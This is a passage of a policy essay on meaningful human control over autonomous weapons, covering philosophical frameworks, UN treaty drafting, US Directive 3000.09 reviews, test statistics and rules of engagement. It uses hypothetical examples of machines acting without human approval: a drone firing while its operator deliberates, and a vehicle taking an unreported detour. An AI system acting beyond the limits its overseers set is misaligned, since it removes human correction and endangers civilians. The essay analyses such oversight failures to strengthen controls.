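In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain why only some kinds of control matter morally. They adapted a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarizes the theory as holding that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons for and against acting and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these two requirements into conditions for machines, which they called tracking and tracing.

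Tracking means that the system, including both its people and its machines, responds to the moral reasons that matter to those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy an ammunition truck but has good reason to spare a bus. If the drone attacks even after the bus pulls up beside the truck, the system has failed to track that reason. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

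This theory does not require a person to trigger each attack. An unwatched drone over an empty desert might meet both conditions. Having an officer approve every strike would meet neither if the officer did not understand the software. The theory is hard to apply in an inspection because tracking depends on how the system would behave in situations that have not happened yet, and trials can cover only some of these.

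The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini instead derived, from the main objections to autonomous weapons, three roles that people must always fill for control to be meaningful. As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the person has enough control for a court to convict them if the attack is a crime. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes any decision about somebody's life.

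Amoroso and Tamburrini also rank five ways of dividing the work between a person and a program, from most human control to least. In the first, a person selects the target and starts the attack. In the second, the program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. In the third, the program selects a single target and a person must approve it. The fourth has a human on the loop, and the fifth has a human out of the loop. By default, they would require one of the first two. States could agree on exceptions that depend on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works. For example, supervision might be enough for a system that defends only against incoming objects in a well-understood setting.

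Unlike the ICRC, Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid any lower level of control that states had not expressly agreed to. This rule would cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet, but an army would need other governments' consent to keep using some weapons it already has. The military powers that refused to negotiate prohibitions in Geneva would probably oppose this rule even more strongly.

### One checklist, three systems

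Article 36's four elements give very different results for the three systems in the table. The gun is a ship-defence weapon such as Phalanx. The loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, is Israel's Harpy NG. It can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours without an operator. The third system is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants.

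Accounts of Lavender contradict each other. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Staff reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that such systems helped human analysts rather than replacing them, and that the reported figures were baseless.

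| Element | Ship's close-in gun | Radar-hunting loitering munition | Target-recommending system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable technology | Mostly. It fires at objects with a set speed and angle of approach, which can include friendly ones | Partly. It homes in on known signals, but people or vehicles may have moved next to the radar | Doubtful. Its results depend on intelligence that changes and may be wrong |
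| Accurate information | The crew can monitor nearby ships and aircraft | The user knows the search area, but not which radar it will hit or when | Good only if the analyst sees the evidence behind the recommendation |
| Timely judgement and intervention | The crew decide when to switch it on, then have seconds to stop it | The main judgement comes at launch. Later intervention needs a working link | Ample in principle, but about twenty seconds in the disputed account of Lavender |
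| Accountability | Mainly the commander who authorises automatic fire | Mainly the commander who sets the area and time | The approving officer, though many others shaped the recommendation |

Amoroso and Tamburrini's ranking places the recommending system above the other two for human control, because a person chooses or at least approves each target. The checklist shows that this may give the person little control if they lack time and evidence. The gun leaves hardly any time to intervene, so a standard based only on the operator's place in the loop would restrict it more than the recommending system. Yet the gun is usually the least troubling of the three, because it mostly fires at missiles over open water.

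### American, British and UN wordings

The US directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" does not mention control. A commander can exercise judgement before launch, by studying the area and the weapon's test results, and then leave the drone to search with nobody watching. This makes the American phrase the easiest of the three to reconcile with an unsupervised weapon.

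The Cove quotes a 2024 UK Ministry of Defence publication on AI that calls for "appropriate human oversight", and wider British policy that refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Oversight suggests that someone monitors the system, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The 2024 publication covers defence AI in general, so it also applies to software that only recommends targets. The United Kingdom also interprets control broadly. At UN talks in September 2026, its delegate said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls needed to comply with the law, so limits in a weapon's software or on where it operates could also count.

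The UN draft is much more specific. The convention's group of government experts agreed provisionally in December 2025 on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) lists measures that states should take to secure it:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Make sure that users can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks.
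- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during use.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

This draft would count against a drone that rewrote its own target profile in flight, a case the short American and British phrases do not address. It would allow a drone that nobody could recall if the drone destroyed itself at the end of its mission. The draft's measures are worded as things states "should" do. It prohibits outright the use of a weapon if users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, but it does not prohibit a weapon simply because it lacks human control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for a prohibition on weapons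 that lack human control and for the return of a deleted requirement that effects be "traceable and explainable".

The experts also moved the phrase from a section on existing law to one on rules for autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which follows the talks for disarmament campaigners. Unlike an existing duty, which already binds every state, a new one would bind only the states that accepted it. Article 36 (2025) had called the link between human control and compliance with the law central to the text. The December draft kept that link in the section on rules for autonomous weapons.

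The experts' final session, which opened on 31 August 2026, included an argument over word order. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records responses to a proposal to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the original order could suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. Singapore opposed a related proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become merely remote or procedural.

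The ICRC took a middle position, saying the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. It still regarded all the listed measures as a compulsory minimum, while Canada said that none was obligatory and that they did not all have to be applied together. Under the ICRC's reading, the drone unit would need a time limit, a boundary and a limit on targets, whereas under Canada's the commander could choose among them according to the circumstances.

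These differences matter when allies fight together. An article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a strike recommendation from a partner's AI model, with ninety seconds to authorise it and thirty for legal advice. Australia has not published a standard for this situation, so the commander has to ask whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own. The article argues that, in practice, Australian commanders follow the standard the partner has built into the tool.

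### Control spread over a weapon's life

Trabucco illustrates a wider view of control with a hypothetical drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle. It predicts they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Investigators would ask whether the operator had control. Trabucco thinks they should also look at the designers, who allowed the drone to fire without an answer, and at the campaign planner who sent it there.

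She identifies three stages at which people exercise control. Designers set the limits of the weapon's behaviour. Planners decide whether to use it in a city, in a desert or at sea. Operators supervise the attack, but earlier choices affect how well they can do it. For example, an officer may approve a strike if the screen shows a 95% probability that a truck is hostile, but reject it if the screen emphasises the 5% chance that it is not.

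This view reveals faults that nobody could correct in the last fifteen seconds, and it fits how armies work. But it makes it easier for people to blame one another. The planner may assume that the operator will spot the farmer's truck, while the operator may assume that the designer made the software reliable. Trabucco does not claim that the stages together amount to meaningful control. A government that relies on this view should at least be able to say, for each stage, who could have stopped the weapon and what information they had.

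### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They define control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and argue that it fails when an enemy jams the link and that it wastes the speed of an autonomous system. They base their alternative on mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the mission.

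Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but the vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it once the message arrives. They regard this as a good use of initiative because the vehicle served the commander's main purpose.

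The example is less reassuring if the machine carries a warhead. A drone that lost its link might attack an ammunition truck outside its permitted area because the commander wanted to stop ammunition getting through, and approving the attack afterwards could not undo any deaths. Commanders also delegate to soldiers partly because they trust each other, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that this trust does not apply to machines in the same way. They would secure accountability at the level of the whole unit, but criminal courts convict individuals.

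Precise orders are still an advantage of this approach, because an inspector can check whether a detour exceeded 5% much more easily than whether a commander used "appropriate" judgement. For weapons, however, the limits on where and what to attack would have to be absolute. Command would then closely resemble control in the UN draft, where people set limits before launch that the weapon cannot change.

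### The operator who takes the blame

The main weakness of a vague standard is that an army can formally meet it by giving the decision to someone with no real power. An officer at a drone unit's screen may have twenty seconds to approve a strike on a truck, no access to the underlying intelligence, and superiors who expect quick approval. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much, give further reason to doubt such approvals. If the truck turns out to be full of farmers, the record will still show that the officer approved the strike.

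The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation that built or bought it. Elish cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. This misled the operators, who misread the situation and took much of the blame.

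This is almost the reverse of Sparrow's responsibility gap, because there is somebody convenient to blame. Demanding only an accountable human could therefore make matters worse, because an army might comply by just adding someone's signature.

Drafters in Geneva tried to deal with this in a 2024 version of the UN text, which extended the description of autonomous weapons to systems that needed "only nominal human input" after activation. Article 36 (2024) supported the clause as a guard against bad-faith readings, but the clause does not appear in the December 2025 draft. The report that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 may partly fill the gap, because it covers systems "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. On a literal reading, a drone that can attack by itself would qualify even if an officer approved every strike.

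The definition could also cover more than states intended. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that sensors and analytical software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon because they could feed information to one. Software that recommends targets might then fall under the rules if an army connected it to such a weapon, but probably not if it sent its results only to people, however little time those people had.

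Supporters of a general standard reply that its vagueness is useful. A rule requiring thirty seconds of deliberation would make a ship's gun useless against a missile, yet thirty seconds might be far too little before an attack on a house. A loose phrase can also attract governments that would reject a detailed one. The law of armed conflict already relies on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", whose application depends on the circumstances.

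That is a good reason not to set one figure for every weapon, but armies can still set figures for each type. The drone unit's government could keep "meaningful human control" as its general rule and publish the minimum decision time, the evidence an officer must see and the officer's power to refuse. It could also record how often officers reject the software's recommendations. A low rejection rate would not prove that officers were approving recommendations without checking them, since the software might be very accurate. But if inspectors inserted some recommendations they knew were wrong and the officers approved those too, the army could hardly claim that its officers were in control.

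## Reviewing and testing a weapon before it is fielded

Engineers have to test how often a drone's software mistakes a farm truck for an army truck before it is used, because the officer at the drone unit's screen cannot measure this during an attack. Lawyers also need the result for the weapon review. In the United States, some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials.

### The legal review

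Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol lays down no procedure, but reviewers generally ask questions like these:

- Does a treaty already ban this type of weapon, as one does for blinding lasers?
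- Would it cause injuries worse than its military purpose requires?
- Can its users direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects?
- Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

The drone carries an ordinary explosive charge, so the injuries and environmental damage it causes raise no new issue. It is much harder to say whether users can direct it at a military objective when the software picks the truck. The answer depends on the software's error rate and on who else uses the road, so the lawyers' opinion can be no more reliable than the engineers' data. The lawyers might approve the drone for a desert without civilian traffic and reject it for this road. That approval would protect the farmers only if the people who write the unit's orders received its conditions.

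Each state reviews its own weapons, with no outside body to check the result and no duty to publish it. Relatively few states have confirmed having a regular review procedure. Reviewers judge a weapon mainly by its normal, expected use, and a commander may later use it differently.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews. The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), calls for a legal review whenever the armed forces intend to acquire or modify an autonomous weapon. Reviewing modifications is important for software because an update that changes which trucks the drone attacks could make a lawful weapon unlawful, even though the aircraft and warhead stay the same.

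### What the tests are for

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need in the conditions they will face. A drone could pass verification by recognising every truck in the designers' image library but fail validation because it misses trucks near the front that are covered in mud and netting. Developers run trials while they are designing the weapon. Later, in operational tests, ordinary troops use it under conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange.

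The Department of Defense requires both kinds of trial for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who takes realistic countermeasures, and that it finishes each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator. Testers must also attack the weapon's software as a hacker would.

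The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It gives no maximum error rate, so someone has to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable, and that decision largely determines how much testing the weapon needs. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

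### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the drone unit's government will accept the weapon only if it attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian trucks it meets. Testers drive civilian trucks past the drone, and it attacks none of them. How many trucks must they test to show that the drone meets the government's limit?

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 30 clean trials it is about 1 in 10, after 300 it is 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is 1 in 1,000. (The exact requirement for 1 in 1,000 is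 2,995 trials.)

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the weapon is safe. A drone with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 encounters would have a 5% chance of passing, and a less reliable drone would have a smaller chance.

Many weapons that meet the standard would also fail this test. A drone with half the permitted failure rate, 1 in 2,000, would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. If testers allow a single failure, they need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. If engineers change the software after that failure, strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

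Even a weapon that meets the standard can kill many civilians if an army uses it often. Suppose the drone passes 50 civilian trucks on each flight. At 1 mistake per 1,000 trucks, it has nearly a 5% chance of attacking one of them before it lands, and 1,000 flights would produce about 50 such attacks. A government that quotes a failure rate should therefore specify whether it means failures per vehicle, per flight or per attack.

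### Why the battlefield breaks the arithmetic

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Driving the same ten trucks past the drone 300 times in one afternoon gives 3,000 results, but they cover only ten trucks in that afternoon's light, and software that recognises a truck at noon will very probably recognise it again a minute later.

It also assumes that the trials resemble the war. If only 60 of the 3,000 take place at dusk, the bound for dusk is about 1 in 20. To prove a rate below 1 in 1,000 separately for every combination of four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and six types of civilian truck, testers would need 360,000 clean trials. They also cannot schedule trials for conditions nobody has thought of. Perhaps farmers on this road carry irrigation pipes, which the software mistakes for rocket tubes, and the drone attacks half the trucks that carry them. If one civilian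 truck in 50 carries pipes, the drone will attack 1 in 100 civilian trucks, ten times the rate that the trials seemed to rule out.

An enemy looks for weaknesses in a weapon's software and uses them repeatedly. A pattern of paint that confuses the software might occur in one ordinary scene in a million, so random trials would almost certainly miss it. Once the enemy discovers the pattern, it can paint all its army trucks that way. It could also disguise civilian trucks as military ones to provoke an atrocity. Testers can have their own people play the enemy, but those people can try only the tricks they think of.

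Trial results apply only to the version of the software that was tested, so updates create a further difficulty. Retraining a recognition program on new pictures can change how it classifies old ones, and it may misidentify trucks it used to classify correctly. The Department of Defense requires further testing after changes to show that critical safety features have not been degraded. It also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements conflict when time is short, because repeating 3,000 trials at 100 a day takes a month, and the enemy may change its camouflage again in that time.

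The directive encourages automated tools such as simulation, which can run millions of encounters overnight. But people building a simulated road can forget to include the irrigation pipes as easily as people building a real one.

Early use may provide better evidence. An army could field the drone with an officer choosing every target, record which trucks the software would have attacked, and compare its choices with the officer's. Thousands of encounters would accumulate quickly on a busy road, with real mud, weather and cargo. The comparison would be only as accurate as the officer's identifications, and it would not show how the software would handle camouflage introduced later. The directive does require monitoring after fielding to detect changes in the surroundings, the data or the way troops use the weapon.

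Trials are much better at exposing a bad weapon than at certifying a good one. A drone that attacks one civilian truck in 20 has a better than 99% chance of attacking at least one in 100 independent trials. This is a strong reason for an army to run 100 trials even when it cannot afford 3,000.

### The senior review in Directive 3000.09

The directive also requires senior Pentagon officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins roughly when a programme moves from maturing the technology to building a particular weapon. Fielding means any operational use, so even a weapon labelled a prototype would need the second approval before being used in operations.

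| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
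| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials, including enemy action | Trials have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

All three officials must agree each time. A working group from the department's legal, testing, AI, policy and military staffs advises them. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, become "substantially" different. The department must judge what counts as substantial, which may be the most important judgement in the process for software that changes every few weeks.

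Weapons intended only for the following uses are exempt from the senior review, although they still need ordinary testing and legal review:

- **Semi-autonomous attack.** The weapon has no mode in which it is intended to select targets itself.
- **Local defence of people.** An operator supervises a weapon that intercepts sudden or massed attacks on a base, ship or vehicle with people in it. It may select only equipment, such as incoming missiles.
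- **Defence of uncrewed craft.** An operator supervises a weapon that protects deployed drones or robotic vessels, again by attacking only equipment.
- **Non-lethal, non-physical force.** The weapon acts against equipment without striking it, for example by jamming.

The exemption for local defence covers a ship's Phalanx gun, but it would not cover a sentry gun that selected and shot people by itself, even with a supervisor watching. The drone unit's aircraft would be exempt if officers always chose the trucks, but would need both approvals if it had a switch that let it choose for itself. The directive excludes several things, including mines, cyber weapons and anything that is not a weapon system. Software that only recommends targets to an officer would generally be in this last group, so the kind of military AI that armies use most does not go through the senior review.

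Any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define this term or limit how long a waiver lasts. As the directive is worded, a waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law passed for fiscal year 2026 also requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. The Institute for Law & AI considers this requirement one of the law's most notable AI provisions.

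### How often the review has been used

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon stated that no weapon had yet required the senior review. This was partly because the exemptions cover the defensive guns and operator-directed missiles that US forces already had. The procedure may also have discouraged developers. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to ask. In his view, the 2023 version set out the process. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the rewrite, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

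The department had more reason to use the process after August 2023, when it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, suggested that the programme could lead the department to decide sooner on lethal autonomous weapons. Little about the review's use since then is public. Another law, for fiscal year 2025, requires the defence secretary to report to the congressional defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. Unless the committees or the Pentagon release those reports, outsiders cannot tell how many weapons the officials have considered, or whether they have ever rejected one.

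### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which required the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The secretary must then review the directive every year to keep up with AI.

The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive should change. The new text must respect the chain of command and follow the administration's general policy, which is to speed up the adoption of AI, remove "unnecessary barriers" to its use, and still test it rigorously. That policy could support a shorter senior review, a stricter one or none. The policy also requires AI to be controllable, but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which a person could do without approving any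 individual attack.

Some of the memorandum's other orders could improve testing. It calls for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days, and for a roadmap that includes an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It also requires contracts or other safeguards to prevent companies from making material changes, without the government's knowledge and approval, to systems that forces depend on. The administration mainly wants to stop suppliers from switching off or restricting their products, but the requirement also helps ensure that a drone runs the version of the software that engineers tested.

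As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of a revised directive. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without announcing it. A fiscal year 2024 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it does not require publication. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex for sensitive matters. The 2023 version still applies unless the department has replaced it.

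### The case for speed

In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while rivals developed their own autonomous weapons. A drone that needs two years of approvals may reach the front after the enemy has learned to defeat it, and soldiers may die without it in the meantime. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to address a purchasing system that has fallen behind the technology. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

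The November memo obtained by Vincent sets a demanding schedule for the new command, which is to begin operating on 1 October 2027. It notes that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Modernisation also has some support outside government. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the White House memorandum, including its call for updated policies, on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

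Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected that the department might change policy before thinking through the consequences. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to kill and therefore to go to war. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) attacked the memorandum on civil-liberties grounds, arguing that it pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

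A defence official told NOTUS that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and attributed this to Directive 3000.09. The directive contains no such rule, and its senior review exists largely to consider weapons with no human in the loop. If the official was describing practice, a later order could change it without violating the directive.

Horowitz worried less about the revision because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. They have military reasons to insist on reliability, but less reason to notice when a weapon that works well against the enemy occasionally kills a civilian, particularly if nobody investigates the wreckage.

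Speeding up the approvals is easier to defend than cutting the trials. If the drone waits four months for three signatures, the department can shorten the wait without knowing any less about the weapon. If it cuts 3,000 trials to 300, the lowest failure rate it can rule out rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The waiver already lets the department skip the signatures in an emergency. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). That office oversees realistic testing and judges whether major weapons have met the standards, so the cut would affect the part of the process that is hardest to replace.

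### The bills in Congress

A defence secretary can rewrite or cancel a directive but not a law, so several members of Congress want to put the main safeguards into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. The section on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

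As Liang describes it, the draft would write the existing senior review into law and set criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The register could be the most useful of these measures for testers, because it would collect evidence from real operations that no test range can supply.

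The draft largely endorses the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. In this area, it categorically prohibits only letting AI or autonomous systems decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argued in July that the Senate proposals still left important gaps in the protection of civilians.

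The House Armed Services Committee approved a sparer version on 5 June. It would tell the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and consider many of the same issues, but would leave most of the decisions to the department. The committee's draft also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Under the House version, the secretary could consider the senior review and then weaken it, whereas under the Senate version the secretary would have to ask Congress to amend the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that new technology could make a policy outdated within six months, which is a reason for caution about fixed rules. Congress could allow for this by fixing who must approve a weapon and what evidence they must see, while leaving the technical standards to the department.

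The full House passed its bill on 22 July. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging members to include strong safeguards in the final act. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but their announcement did not indicate whether the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons remained. Negotiators named the bill the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026), and its research title includes sections on regional test hubs, an alternative testing route for some programmes, and corridors where forces can test and train with small drones.

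## Writing rules of engagement for AI-enabled weapons

Lawyers and officials may approve the drone only for roads without civilian traffic, but that condition protects civilians only once it is in the unit's rules of engagement, the orders that tell the unit when and what to attack. Governments have long written these rules for people, who can interpret a vague phrase or notice when following a rule would be absurd. An autonomous weapon needs its rules as coordinates, times and lists, and there are some rules it cannot reliably apply in any form.

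### Who issues the rules

Rules for real operations are nearly always secret, so outsiders learn about them mainly from public drafting guides. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers a menu of model rules with blanks for details such as the area or the type of weapon. Four current or former officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States drafted it. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* has the same purpose.

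The rules come down the chain of command. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves standing rules for operations abroad and can add others for a region or a mission. Each commander below can add restrictions. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) gives the example of a task force commander whose superiors allow artillery to fire at places nobody can observe. The commander can forbid such fire, but could not allow it if the superiors had forbidden it. Some permissions are "retained", meaning troops may use them only after a named senior commander agrees, either case by case or for a set period.

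The law of armed conflict limits what rules of engagement can allow, and policy usually limits it further. For example, a government may forbid any attack that it expects to harm civilians, even if the harm would be proportionate. It may also order troops to disable a bridge instead of destroying it. The drone unit's ban on strikes near the border is also a policy limit, meant to keep a neighbouring state out of the war.

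Countries differ over what commanders may do when the rules do not mention something. The US standing rules are permissive. The redacted copy released by the Department of Defense (2023) lets commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it requires higher approval or has been restricted. Cole and colleagues take the opposite, restrictive approach, in which commanders have no authority beyond self-defence for anything the rules leave out. The difference matters for new types of weapon, which the rules may not yet cover. Once the Pentagon had fielded a self-targeting drone, commanders under the permissive approach could use it until someone imposed a limit, but under the restrictive approach they would need permission first.

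Cole and colleagues already offer a model for such a permission. They allow "unobserved indirect fire", such as shelling where nobody can see the shells land, only if a rule authorises it. A drone that searches for targets without a video link arguably belongs in the same category, because nobody sees what it is about to hit.

The American system is also biased towards permissiveness. US commanders who tighten rules the Secretary has approved must report this up the chain as soon as practicable. The requirement lets the Secretary see whether local caution is undermining the mission, but it may also discourage commanders from being cautious.

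### Identifying a target and judging a threat

Most rules of engagement require positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that a target is what the attacker believes it to be. The Sanremo model rules let a commander specify the evidence required. One version requires someone to see the target, if necessary through binoculars. Others require identification by a chosen number of methods from a list that includes thermal imaging, intercepted signals, engine noise and the route a vehicle has taken. Another bars the use of information from a named source, and a commander could use it to forbid strikes based only on an AI recommendation.

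US troops may attack people on identification alone only if they belong to a "declared hostile force", a group that senior authorities have named as an enemy. Even then, troops may not attack members who have surrendered or who are out of the fight because they are wounded or sick. Before attacking anyone else, troops generally need to see a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the troops or people they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, although under the US rules "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

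Cole and colleagues look for both the capability and the intention to attack, and they warn that no checklist is conclusive. Indications include aiming a weapon, coming within firing range and passing on the location of troops. Soldiers at a checkpoint can test a driver's intentions by using signs, barriers, loudspeakers and warning shots and watching how the driver reacts. A drone circling over a road can do little of this. It may record that a truck kept moving after a warning, but it cannot determine whether the driver is a suicide bomber or is deaf, frightened or taking a sick child to hospital.

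Autonomous weapons are therefore better suited to rules based on a target's status than to rules based on its conduct. But even a status-based rule may require a judgement about conduct. The Sanremo model rule on hostile forces covers civilians "taking a direct part in hostilities", and a machine might have to infer this from whether a man is carrying a spade or a rifle. A rule for the drone unit would be much safer if it left out these civilians and named only enemy military vehicles.

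### Self-defence

Restrictions on a mission do not normally limit self-defence. Under the US rules, unit commanders always keep the right and the duty to defend their units, but they may restrict individual soldiers' self-defence. Some other countries let higher authorities limit a unit's self-defence too. Cole and colleagues permit force only if other ways of stopping the attack have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough, whereas the US rules encourage troops to calm the situation if they have time but do not require it.

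If guns across the border shell the drone unit, its commander may be entitled to strike them despite the five-kilometre ban. Programming this exception into an autonomous drone would be dangerous, because the drone would have to identify a hostile act before lifting its own boundary, and a mistake could send it into a neutral country. The unit should leave the exception to its commander, who can decide that an attack is under way and launch a drone with new limits.

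### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence units have a shorter set of orders for how readily they may fire, called weapons control status:

- **Weapons hold.** Fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- **Weapons tight.** Fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free.** Fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

U.S. Air Force doctrine allows senior air-defence commanders to delegate authority over this status to the tactical level, so a unit can change it quickly as the threat changes. The states were designed for air defence, where a commander may be able to keep civilian aircraft away. Even there, identification can fail, as when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. On the drone unit's road, "free" would permit an attack on every farm truck that did not identify itself. "Tight" is more restrictive, but if software decides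 what counts as positively hostile, the protection it gives is limited by the software's accuracy.

### Which rules a machine can apply

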